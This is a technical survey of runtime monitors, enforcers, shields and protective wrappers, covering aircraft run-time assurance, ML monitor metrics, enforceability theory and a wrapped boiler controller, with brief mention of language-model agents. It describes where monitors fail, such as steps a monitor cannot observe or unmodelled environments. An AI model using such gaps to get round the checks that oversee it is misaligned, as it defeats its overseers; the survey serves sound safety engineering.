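# Runtime monitors and enforcers: blocking unacceptable outputs and signalling failure to a partner system

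## What runtime monitors and enforcers do

A runtime monitor checks whether the behaviour of one part of a computer system is acceptable as that part runs. An enforcer is a monitor that can also act on the result, by stopping, dropping, replacing or adding outputs before they take effect. Engineers put monitors and enforcers around parts whose behaviour they cannot fully guarantee, such as software bought from another company or a neural network, which learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A second system is usually ready to take over when the enforcer blocks something. The practice comes from safety engineering, and developers now apply it to language models and to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using software tools.

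### One case and its vocabulary

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard study, describes a wingman aircraft controlled by a neural network. At regular intervals, the network issues a command for pitch, roll, speed and yaw. A separate module checks the command against collision-avoidance limits and a geofence, a boundary the aircraft must not cross. If the command satisfies every limit, the module passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the module blocks it and sends the nearest safe command. A second device monitors the aircraft's reported position. If the aircraft breaks a preset safety limit, this device signals a selector switch, which gives control to a human safety pilot who has been following the flight.

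The aircraft example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. The network is the *component*, the part whose outputs are not trusted enough to use unchecked. Each control step is a *demand*, a single case the component has to handle. In other systems, a demand might be a customer's request or a camera image. A command that would carry the aircraft over the geofence is an *unacceptable output* because it breaks a stated requirement, even if the sky on the other side is empty. The safety pilot is the *partner system*, a term that also covers backup controllers, other models and the program that called the component. The partner acts on the *failure signal*, an explicit message that the component produced no usable result for the current demand. The *fallback* is whatever happens after a block, whether a handover or a simple stop.

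An enforcer can also alter a component's inputs as well as its outputs. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) places one between a program and its environment to do both. Engineers call such a layer a *wrapper*. The programs in that paper have to respond at every tick of a clock, so the wrapper cannot halt them or delay an output, and must produce an acceptable value immediately. An autopilot's enforcer has the same constraint, but an enforcer for a program that drafts letters can hold the output back while checking it.

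Not every monitor can do this. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes runtime verification, adaptation and enforcement. In verification, the monitor only flags a violation. Adaptation may let the violation happen and then limits the damage, while enforcement prevents it. The wingman's command check is therefore enforcement, and the device that calls in the pilot is adaptation, since it acts only after the aircraft has broken a limit. Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, make a similar distinction between monitors that report and "failure prevention monitors". The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) can suppress or delay an event, or insert one that the system should have produced but did not. It changes nothing when the system behaves safely.

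Enforcers have worked on real aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a May 2016 flight in which a student F-16 pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before its automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that a newer safety filter passed all 14 test points on a modified F-16 in September 2024, even when the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), on software that lets language models fly drones, describes a flight in which the server rejected a target 30 metres outside the geofence. The drone held its position and then landed normally.

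Human pilots flew both jets, though, and a test script issued the drone's bad command, so no learned component made the mistake in these flights. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a test of a learned component, a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft by estimating the centreline's position from camera images. To provoke errors, the engineers trained the network only on morning images and then ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. They first ordered the aircraft to slow down, which gave the network time to improve its estimate, and ordered it to halt only if that was not enough.

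### Before, inside or after the component

A check placed before the component can examine its input but not its output. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, put two such checks in front of a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path that the designers allowed for. The other measures four properties of the image, including brightness, and rejects the image if any value is extreme compared with the training images. Such checks are good at catching faulty sensors and changes in light or weather, according to Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They are poor at catching an unfamiliar object in a familiar-looking scene. They also do not show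 whether the component would have given a correct output, because networks often handle strange inputs correctly and sometimes fail on ordinary ones.

A check can read the values that a neural network computes on the way to its answer. Dario and colleagues' third check compares the values in the last layer before the output with those recorded from correct detections in training. This gives information about how the component interpreted the demand, which an input check does not provide. But an unusual pattern may come from a strange image or from a misreading of a normal one, and the check cannot distinguish the two. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer to monitor or which technique to use, and results vary between datasets. A company that rents a model over the internet may also have no access to the internal values that these checks need.

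A check placed after the component tests the output that the rest of the system is about to use. It can compare a command with a geofence without knowing why the component produced that command. It can also look for inconsistent outputs, such as an object that appears and disappears from one video frame to the next. But it often lacks independent knowledge of the world. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a self-driving car whose perception system misses a pedestrian. If the safety check relies on the same perception system, it misses the pedestrian too and approves a path through them. The network's own confidence is little help, because it can be high even when the network is wrong. The monitors on Cofer's taxiing aircraft avoid this problem by working out the distance from the centreline with satellite positioning,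 inertial sensors and conventional image processing, none of which depends on the network.

### Four outcomes and two kinds of coverage

Every check has four possible outcomes. A *correct pass* lets an acceptable output through, and a *correct block* stops an unacceptable one. A *false block* stops a demand that the component would have handled acceptably, and a *missed failure* lets an unacceptable output through. Papers on classifiers often call a false block a "false positive", because in those papers a positive result means a rejection.

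Dario and colleagues tested their runway detector on 2,212 synthetic images. They counted an image as a failure if the network missed the runway or marked it too inaccurately. With no checks, the network failed on about 20 percent of images. With all three checks, the results per thousand images were as follows:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Checks pass the image** | 487 correct passes | 105 missed failures |
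| **Checks block the image** | 311 false blocks | 97 correct blocks |

The paper gives three of these numbers under names from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). Correct blocks are the "safety gain", missed failures the "residual hazard" and false blocks the "availability cost".

The literature uses "coverage" for two different ratios in the table. The first is *detection coverage*, the share of unacceptable outputs that the monitor catches, which was 97 out of 202, or 48 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby use the word in roughly this sense when they write about guards. The second is the *answered share*, the share of demands that the component is allowed to answer, which was 592 out of 1,000, or 59 percent. Work on selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer, uses "coverage" in this second sense. Confusing the two can lead to serious errors.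 For example, when Dario and colleagues added a medium dose of random noise to the images, the image-statistics check blocked every image, so its detection coverage was 100 percent but its answered share was zero.

A monitor can also raise its detection coverage just by blocking more. The three runway checks together blocked 41 percent of the images. Blocking that many at random would have caught about 41 percent of the failures, so a detection coverage of 48 percent is only a little better than chance. The failure rate was 20 percent across all images and 18 percent among those that got through. The internal check discriminated best, blocking 11 percent of images on its own and catching 20 percent of the failures. The two input checks did hardly better than chance on these images, but an image check is useful in cases like the noise test, where the network failed on 82 percent of images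 with heavy noise and refusing them all was sensible. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which block this many correct outputs are not ready for safety-critical use.

### Why check at run time

Engineers prefer to establish that a system is reliable enough before it goes into service. For the most critical systems, testing alone cannot establish this. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as the standard for commercial aircraft, and a test would have to run for about 115,000 years to support that rate. So engineers rely on understanding the design. They trace each piece of the program back to a requirement, look for faults, and argue that few or none remain.

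That approach is unavailable when nobody can inspect or explain the design. This problem first arose with bought-in software. A company building a critical system may want to use a commercial product whose inner workings it has never seen, known in the trade as "software of uncertain pedigree". One answer was to put a protective wrapper around the product. Bloomfield and Rushby see their approach to machine learning as very close to the methods of that time.

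The builders of a machine-learning component can read every number in it and still not know why it works. Ferreira and colleagues list the obstacles to checking networks that interpret camera images: the network learns from examples, so no full specification exists to check it against; its reasoning is opaque; and the range of possible images is far too large to test. Cofer relates the difficulty to aviation rules, which require evidence that software meets its requirements and does nothing else. Nothing in a learned component's source code traces back to a requirement, so developers cannot collect the usual evidence.

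Conditions also change after testing ends. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that a learned system can keep returning well-formed answers while those answers get worse, with no error message. This is a good reason to monitor, but it doesn't show that monitors work. Of the 78 sources in the review that present a monitoring approach or tool, only nine evaluate it in live production, and 45 offer no formal evaluation.

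### Trusting the component or guarding it

When nobody can verify a component, engineers can either try to make it trustworthy through careful training, fine-tuning and examination, or leave it untrusted and surround it with simpler parts that they can verify. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call these approaches "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", and firmly favour the second. They consider aligning opaque models (making them reliably pursue what people intend) intractable, but external checking only hard.

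The best argument for guarding is that the safety proof doesn't depend on how the guarded system works. A guard that keeps an aircraft inside a geofence needs the aircraft's position and a way to turn it round, but not a model of how the neural network chooses a route. The proof therefore gets no harder as the network grows more complex, as Hobbs and colleagues observe, and engineers need not repeat it each time someone retrains the network. *Certified Control* (2021) makes the same point about simple backup controllers, such as the one on the Boeing 777 that follows the control laws of the older 747. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the learned controller as supplying the capability, with its authority to act depending on the check.

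The case for working on the component itself starts from requirements that no simple guard can check. A geofence is easy to enforce because position is easy to measure. But a self-driving car has to recognise pedestrians, and a guard that does so probably needs machine learning of its own, which brings back the original problem. A cruder guard, such as automatic emergency braking, is easier to verify but covers only some of the dangers and may brake hard for a cardboard box. In office work, it can be hard even to define a correct output. Cofer, who favours guarding, asks on one of his slides whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the component.

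Bloomfield and Rushby accept much of this. They treat the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and some of the designs they recommend use learned checks in the middle layers with a conventional guard behind them. They support their claim that alignment is intractable more with argument than with measurement, and the runway experiment illustrates that guarding a learned component is also hard. Hobbs and colleagues say that run-time checks should add to some existing confidence in the component, not replace it.

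Nuclear power stations already divide the work in this way. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it strays, and a shutdown system guarantees safety if both fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, but the other two still have to be good because they reduce the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

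## Which rules an enforcer can guarantee

Engineers can prove that an enforcer works without knowing how the component it guards works, but only if the rule is enforceable, and some rules aren't, however carefully engineers build the enforcer. Which rules are enforceable depends on what the enforcer can observe and which actions it can stop or change. Computer security researchers worked out much of the theory, beginning with monitors that can only halt a program.

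### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it just before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has information only about the steps so far and the step the program is about to take, not about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only *safety properties*. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where any violation shows within a finite number of steps. The "bad thing" need not be harmful. For example, the rule that a program never prints the same line twice is a safety property.

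For the argument, let a *run* be the sequence of steps that a component takes, which may end or go on forever. A rule P applies to the set S of all the runs that the component can produce, and the monitor needs a test p that works on the single run in front of it. In the formulas below, τ is a finite run, τσ is τ followed by further steps σ, and σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. Enforcement by halting requires three things:

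1. The rule judges each run by itself, because the monitor never observes the others: P(S) = (∀σ ∈ S: p(σ)).
2. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair it. The program might stop before making the repair, so the monitor cannot wait for one: ¬p(τ) ⇒ (∀σ: ¬p(τσ)).
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps, since the monitor has to halt the program at some definite point: ¬p(σ) ⇒ (∃i: ¬p(σ[..i])).

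A geofence rule meets all three conditions. One flight is enough to show that an aircraft crossed the boundary, flying back does not undo the crossing, and the crossing happens at a definite moment.

Meeting the conditions is necessary but not always enough. The monitor must also be able to compute that a run has broken the rule. Later researchers added this requirement, as Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier recount in *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (2010). The monitor must also be able to stop the offending step, which is a problem for rules that set deadlines.

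### An automaton for one rule

Schneider writes such rules as *security automata*. A security automaton has a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. His first example, for programs that might leak data, forbids any Send after a FileRead. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and starts in "no file read". A FileRead moves it to "file read", and any other step leaves it where it is. In "file read", every step except Send leaves it where it is, and Send has no permitted move. Before each step of the program, the monitor checks for a matching move from the current state. If there is one, the program takes the step. If not, the monitor halts the program.

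Suppose a program attempts Send, FileRead and Compute, in that order. The automaton starts in the "no file read" state, where it allows the Send and stays in the same state. The FileRead moves it to the "file read" state. Compute is allowed there because it is not a Send, so the automaton accepts the whole run.

Now suppose the program attempts FileRead, Compute, Send. FileRead again takes the automaton to "file read", and Compute passes. The automaton has no move for Send from that state, so the monitor halts the program before the message leaves. The same Send passed in the other run because the program had not yet read a file. The automaton keeps only the part of the history that the rule needs, in this case a single yes or no for whether the program has read a file.

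The guarantee holds only if the engineer's definition of Send covers every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The program must also be unable to alter the automaton's state or take steps that the monitor does not observe. Monitors for several such rules can run side by side and together enforce all of them, so engineers can write a long policy as a collection of small automata.

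### Information flow and availability

A rule about information flow might require that a program's public output reveal nothing about a secret. If the secret is 1, a program that copies it and a program that always outputs 1 produce the same run. Only a comparison with a run where the secret is 0 would distinguish them. The rule is therefore about the set of possible runs, and no test on a single run can express it.

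Availability is unenforceable for a different reason. An availability rule might say that no user waits forever for a shared resource, such as a printer. However long someone has waited, the printer might become free at the next step, so no finite run proves a violation. Schneider's example from online shopping shows the same limit. An automaton can stop a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can choose not to act.

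A maximum waiting time turns availability into a safety property. If no user may wait more than 100 steps for a printer, a violation can be detected at step 101, and a monitor can prevent it by halting the system at step 100. Halting satisfies the rule, but the user still doesn't get the printer. If the limit is 100 seconds, the rule is still a safety property, but halting doesn't prevent a violation because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider concludes that the kind of monitor he studies cannot enforce a limit in seconds.

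He also considers a gentler response than halting, in which the monitor notifies the program that it attempted a forbidden step and lets it try another. This resembles a failure signal to the calling program. This option does not let a monitor enforce any additional rules. A monitor that always had to use it could enforce fewer, because a program can reach a point where every possible next step breaks the rule. The monitor must therefore still be able to halt the program, for example when a user has already waited the full 100 steps for a printer that is still busy.

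### Enforcing a stricter rule

When a monitor cannot enforce a rule P directly, engineers can have it enforce a stricter rule P′ that implies P. Schneider observes that monitors said to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule of this kind, such as "No Send after FileRead". A program that sends no messages after reading a file cannot send the file's contents in a message. Ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property, so a monitor that enforces P′ also enforces P.

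But the stricter rule also forbids runs that the original rule allows. For example, the automaton halts a program that reads a public train timetable and then sends a meeting invitation, even though the program leaks nothing. The monitor applied its rule correctly, but this is a false block because the aim was to prevent leaks. Schneider's limiting case is a rule that forbids every run. A monitor can enforce it without missing a failure, but the component never does any work. A proof that an enforcer guarantees a rule therefore does not show how much acceptable behaviour remains.

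### Dropping and adding actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, set two requirements for an enforcer. *Soundness* means that everything the enforcer lets out obeys the rule. *Transparency* means that the enforcer preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. An enforcer that discards everything is sound if doing nothing obeys the rule, but it is not transparent.

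They also give the enforcer more to do than halt. They picture it as an editor working on a stream of actions, and define four kinds of automaton by the changes that each can make:

| Automaton | Powers | A rule it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Halt the component | No Send after FileRead |
| Suppression | Halt, or drop single actions | Users must log in with authentication |
| Insertion | Halt, or add actions | Cable-car passengers must show a ticket |
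| Edit | Halt, drop and add | Shoppers must pay for the apples they take |

The cable-car rule shows why halting a run is not always enough. Passengers may board once and must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, before or after boarding. If a truncation automaton lets a passenger board before showing a ticket, the passenger may never show one, so the enforcer is unsound. If it halts the run instead, it may stop a passenger who was about to show a ticket, so it is not transparent. An insertion automaton solves this by adding the action "show ticket to driver" before the boarding. The passenger can still show a ticket later, because showing it twice counts as equivalent to showing it once.

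Dropping actions helps in the login case. The suppression automaton drops a user's unauthenticated login. If an authenticated login follows, the user has lost nothing, because on this system the two logins together have the same effect as the authenticated one alone. If none follows, no forbidden login has taken place.

Enforcing the apple market's rule requires both powers. A shopper may take apples and pay in either order, but the enforcer must not let either action through alone. The edit automaton holds back the first action and releases both together once the second arrives. Databases treat transactions similarly, so a transfer between two accounts happens either completely or not at all.

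How much these powers add depends on how strictly one defines transparency. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement "precise" if the enforcer outputs each action of a valid run before it processes the next one. If enforcement must be precise and the component might attempt any sequence of actions, all four automata enforce exactly the safety properties, because an enforcer that has changed the beginning of a run can't undo the change if the run later turns out to be valid. An enforcer can do more if engineers already know that some sequences never occur. For example, when a tool has inserted a "close" action at every exit from a program, a monitor can safely let the program open a file because the close will follow.

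The larger gain comes from allowing delays and harmless changes. An edit automaton can hold back every action until the run so far obeys the rule, then release them all. For runs that eventually end, this enforces any rule that judges runs one at a time and that a computer can check, provided the rule allows the component to do nothing. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) later found, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, that for runs that may never end, the method works for infinite renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far is valid at infinitely many points. Every safety property qualifies, and so do some other rules, such as one that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. To enforce that rule, the enforcer holds back every action until the audit happens.

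An enforcer still cannot guarantee availability without a time limit if there are several resources. Suppose that every resource a program opens must eventually close, and that the program opens 1, opens 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, closes 3, and so on forever. Each resource eventually closes, so the run is valid. But after the start at least one resource is always open, so the enforcer can never release the actions it has held back.

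Holding actions back also has practical limits. An autopilot's enforcer cannot wait, so it must decide on each action as it arrives and can enforce only safety properties. In office software, actions that involve the outside world are the difficulty. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and then acts on the reply. The enforcer cannot pretend to have sent the email and wait to see whether the program misuses the reply, because no reply will come until the email is actually sent.

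### Actions that an enforcer can only observe

Schneider's monitors can stop any step except the passage of time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalizes this exception by dividing actions into *controllable* ones, which the enforcer can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can detect but not prevent. Clock ticks are only observable, and so are failures, since an enforcer that could prevent failures would not need to react to them.

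A rule that forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure is enforceable because only a login can break it, and the enforcer can control logins. The enforcer cannot prevent the failure or make time pass faster, but it can count clock ticks and refuse every login until three time units have passed.

The other rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. After a request and three ticks, the run still obeys the rule, so a transparent enforcer must let it continue. The fourth tick breaks the rule, and no enforcer can prevent a tick. The enforcer could guarantee the deadline by enforcing a stricter rule that forbids all requests, but then there would be no deliveries.

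Basin and colleagues prove general conditions for enforceability that are both necessary and sufficient, whereas Schneider's were only necessary. A rule is enforceable exactly when every violation happens at a controllable action, a computer can decide whether a finite run is the beginning of some permitted run, and the component obeys the rule before it has done anything. If a finite-state automaton describes the rule, a program can check these conditions in advance and build the enforcer. For rules described by pushdown automata, which have an unlimited stack for memory, they prove that no program can decide enforceability in every case.

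The test assumes that the enforcer can only permit or refuse. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, add the question of which actions an enforcer can produce itself, and arrive at four types:

| | Enforcer can block it | Enforcer cannot block it |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer can add it** | Controllable: opening a file | Insertable: a delay before processing a request |
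| **Enforcer cannot add it** | Suppressible: decrypting a file | Observable: a clock tick |

In their scheme, "controllable" has a narrower meaning than in Basin and colleagues' and covers only actions that the enforcer can both block and add. This matters for the delivery deadline because an enforcer that can make an acceptable delivery itself could keep the rule by doing so before the fourth tick. This is one reason to have a partner system ready with a usable answer, although the partner then has to meet the deadline too.

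### Computing a shield

In physical systems, an enforcer often cannot block the event that breaks a rule. A valve controller can keep a valve closed, but it cannot stop a tank from overflowing once too much water is on its way. The enforcer has to act while it can still prevent the violation, and it needs a model of the environment to determine when that is. A *shield* is an enforcer constructed automatically from such a model and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step".

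Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, introduced the idea for electronic circuits. In their example, a complicated controller runs the traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never be green on both roads, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must turn red before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that always showed red on both roads would satisfy all three rules, but it would stop the traffic. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require *minimum interference*: the shield changes an output only if it must, and as little as possible. If the controller turns both lights green, the shield turns one of them red. Their shield cannot halt or delay anything, because the crossing needs lights at every moment.

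Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that such an agent has to explore by trying new actions to gather information. Without a shield, some of those actions may be dangerous.

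Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to use as little energy as possible. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds. In the model of the tank, between one and two litres flow in each second when the valve is open and none when it is closed, while between zero and one litre flows out. The model omits how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which the agent has to learn but the shield does not need.

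A program constructs the shield by treating the situation as a game between the environment and the system. Each position in the game records the current state of the rule (for example, how long ago the valve switched) and of the model (how full the tank may be). In each round, the environment chooses an observation that the model allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if the rule is ever broken. The game for the tank has 602 positions.

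The program then works out from which positions the system can avoid losing forever. The standard method begins with every position where the rule still holds. It deletes any position from which the environment can make a move that leaves the system no action leading back into the set. Each deletion may expose further positions, so the program repeats this until nothing more drops out. The positions that remain are the *winning region*, W. If the game is in position g and the latest observation is l, the shield allows these actions:

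safe(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}

Here δ(g, l, a) is the position reached when the system takes action a. The formula only has to cover one step, because the calculation of W already covers all later steps.

For the tank, the shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case six litres flow in and none flow out. That would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, which is acceptable, or from 94 to 100, which breaks the rule. A monitor that only compared the level with the limit would react too late, because the level is still acceptable when the valve opens at 94 litres. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose three litres in three seconds with the valve closed.

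A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The agent can also submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one. A shield placed after the agent has to stay on when training ends. In one version, the agent receives the reward for the replacement action as if it had chosen that action itself, so it has no incentive to learn to avoid unsafe choices.

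### When the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, the action creates a chance of breaking the rule and no later choice can remove that chance. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues call such a shield "maximally permissive" in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the same construction as standard in work on shields since 2015.

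The proof is relative to the model, however. Suppose at least half a litre per second always flows out of the real tank, but the engineers did not know this and allowed for an outflow of zero. Opening the valve at 94 litres would then raise the level to 98.5 at most, but the shield would still forbid it. An overcautious model therefore causes false blocks, just as a stricter rule would. These blocks do not count as unnecessary in the proof of minimum interference, because the proof covers every environment that the model allows and not just the real one.

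An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the inlet can deliver three litres per second, the shield still permits opening the valve at 93 litres, which can bring the level to 102. The shield also stops blocking any actions once the environment contradicts the model, because the system only has to win in environments that fit the model, and every position after a contradiction therefore counts as already won. A sensible design would treat the contradiction as a failure signal and hand control to a partner system that does not depend on the same model. Könighofer and colleagues' 2022 survey describes a related method by Fulton and Platzer, whose learning agent may also choose unsafe actions once the environment departs from the assumptions of the safety proof. In one version, the agent is trained to steer back towards situations that the model covers, which makes unsafe behaviour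 less likely but does not rule it out.

A good model is often hard to get. Könighofer and colleagues note that simplified models can make a system too cautious and can be incorrect for complex applications. A more detailed model leads to a larger game, and the table of safe actions may become too big to compute or store. One alternative is to analyse only the next few steps while the system runs, but the method they describe has no upper limit on how long the analysis takes, so it suits agents that can stop and wait. For systems with continuous motion, finding the maximally permissive enforcer is undecidable in general, so engineers use shields that block more than necessary. The modelling problem is extreme for language-model agents, whose environment may include much of the internet.

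If the environment involves chance, there may be no action that is certain to be safe. *Probabilistic shields* therefore calculate, for each action, the probability that the system will keep to the rule, and block the action if that probability is below a threshold. Giacobbe and colleagues applied shields with a limited look-ahead to 31 Atari video games, using 43 safety rules, and according to the survey this produced the safest game-playing agents available at the time. Probabilistic shields can't guarantee that the system will never break a rule, but they let engineers choose how much risk to accept for better performance.

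## Wrappers that block inputs by rule

A shield needs a model of the component's surroundings, but engineers who buy off-the-shelf software often have much less information, perhaps only a manual and a list of known bugs. They can still put a *protective wrapper* around the unmodified product to check its inputs and outputs against written rules. If the engineers know or suspect that the component mishandles a certain input, the wrapper withholds that input or substitutes a safer one.

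Software that worked well in one setting may need a wrapper in another. *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* (Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek, 1998) gives the example of Ariane 5 flight 501, the rocket's failed first launch in 1996. A root cause was that navigation software reused from the Ariane 4 could not handle the Ariane 5's different flight conditions.

### Writing down acceptable behaviour

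*On Systematic Design of Protectors for Employing OTS Items* (Popov, Riddle and colleagues, 2001) assumes that the component has no full specification, which would be the ideal source of rules. The engineers who assemble the system therefore write their own rules, called *acceptable behaviour constraints*, for what the component and the rest of the system may do to each other. They draw on the vendor's description, their own design, bug reports, experience of how the component behaves, and a list of outcomes that the system must avoid. The constraints apply in both directions, because a broken controller can harm a boiler and a broken sensor can also harm the controller.

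Popov and colleagues illustrate this with a boiler whose controller reads temperature and pressure. A wrapper might distrust a reading for any of these reasons:

- It lies outside the range that the system's designers expected.
- It is changing faster than any reading in the controller's tests.
- It is close to the edge of the controller's specified range, where other users have reported trouble.

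Only the last rule comes from a known failure. The rule about fast changes covers inputs that nobody has tried, and the controller might handle all of them perfectly well. (Statistical novelty checks apply the same idea to learned components.)

A wrapper can block inputs that are only suspected of causing a failure. Van der Meulen, Riddle and colleagues (2005), in *Protective Wrapping of Off-the-Shelf Components*, consider a controller whose manual is unclear about negative pressure readings. They cautiously assume that the controller might do anything when it receives one. When the reading is negative, the wrapper therefore sends the controller a zero instead and turns the burner off, regardless of the controller's commands. A slightly more complicated wrapper could send the last valid reading, which would avoid a sudden jump in the controller's input.

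### The boiler study

Researchers at Newcastle and City universities tested protective wrappers on a more realistic boiler. Experimenting on a real critical system would have been too dangerous, according to *Wrapping the Future* (Anderson, Randell and Romanovsky, 2004), so the team used an industrial simulation, supplied by Honeywell, of a coal-fired boiler that produces steam on demand and its control system. The wrapped component was a PID controller, a very common device that steers a measurement towards a target. It bases each correction on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing.

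The team chose to treat the controller as a black box. They had no full specification of its external behaviour, so they wrote an approximate one as a set of acceptable behaviour constraints. The wrapper was meant only to detect errors and recover from them, not to improve the controller.

At regular intervals, the wrapper checked the sensor readings and settings going into the controller and the commands coming out. It looked for three kinds of cue: a missing signal, a signal that broke a stated limit, and a signal that oscillated too widely or too fast. These are symptoms, and the fault behind them could be anywhere in the system. The wrapper had three ways to respond:

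1. **Reset.** Replace the signal with a normal value and alert the operator.
2. **Wait, then alarm.** Wait to see whether the error goes away. If it doesn't, send an alarm and wait again. If it still persists, shut the boiler down.
3. **Shut down.** Stop the boiler immediately and send an alarm.

The choice depended on which signal was wrong and how:

| Error | Response |
|---|---|
| Any error in a command from the controller | Reset |
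| Any error in a configuration setting | Reset |
| Steam pressure or drum level oscillates | Wait, then alarm |
| Steam pressure or drum level is missing or breaks a limit | Shut down |
| Any error in another sensor reading | Wait, then alarm |

The drum level measures how much water is in the boiler. Too little water lets heat damage the tubes, and too much water can cause corrosion. Excess steam pressure can make the boiler explode. If the oxygen sensor briefly stops sending readings, the wrapper waits and the boiler keeps running. If the drum-level sensor does the same, the wrapper shuts the boiler down, even if there is plenty of water and the only problem is a loose cable. Anderson and colleagues say that a real plant would need a safety analysis to justify this or any other recovery strategy.

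The team tested the wrapper by injecting faults into the simulation. Some faults altered the signals by adding a constant bias or random noise, or by sticking a value at its previous reading or at a random one. Others affected the controller's calculations by briefly setting values to zero or overwriting its control parameters. Anderson and colleagues judged the wrapper "very effective in reducing serious failures of the boiler system" from a preliminary look at the data, but they gave no failure rates.

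Some of these faults should be hard for such a wrapper to catch. Suppose the drum-level signal sticks at a normal value while the drum slowly empties. The signal is present, within its limits and steady, so it produces none of the three cues. The wrapper can react only if the fault eventually disturbs some other signal. Van der Meulen and colleagues acknowledge that reasonableness checks cannot flag a value that is wrong but plausible. Results broken down by fault type would therefore be more informative than an overall verdict.

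### Later work on the boiler

De C. Guerra, Rubira and colleagues (2004), in *A Dependable Architecture for COTS-Based Software Systems using Protective Wrappers*, rebuilt the boiler's control software with a wrapper around each of the three controllers that set the water flow, coal feed and air flow. The paper gives numerical constraints for the air-flow controller. For example, on the simulation's scales, the oxygen target must be between 0 and 0.1 and the coal feed rate between 0 and 1. Neither the coal feed nor the air flow may keep oscillating, and the controller must reply within a set time.

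The wrapper stops any request that breaks a constraint from reaching the controller and raises an exception, an error message that other software can act on. If the controller doesn't reply in time, for example, the exception passes to the main boiler program, which shuts everything down. In *Error Recovery for a Boiler System with OTS PID Controller*, Anderson, Feng and colleagues (2005) also added exception-based recovery to the original wrapper.

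The wrapper for the air-flow controller took about a hundred lines of code and required no change to the controller. De C. Guerra and colleagues injected various faults into a simulation, and the system passed every test, either raising an alarm or stopping safely. These results are evidence that the wrapper did what its designers specified, but they don't establish how often a real boiler would have a fault that the constraints miss, or how often the wrapper would stop a boiler that was working properly. The designers also assumed that sensors and actuators never fail, although the original study treated bad sensor signals as a main source of trouble.

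In 2005, van der Meulen and colleagues, who belonged to the same project, were still calling for experiments to measure error coverage and false-alarm rates. They pointed out that each cue added to a wrapper prevents some uncontrolled failures but also causes more interventions when nothing is wrong. Designers know how to reduce missed failures by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. But they usually don't know how often either occurs, so they can't tell in advance whether reacting to a particular cue will make the system more dependable.

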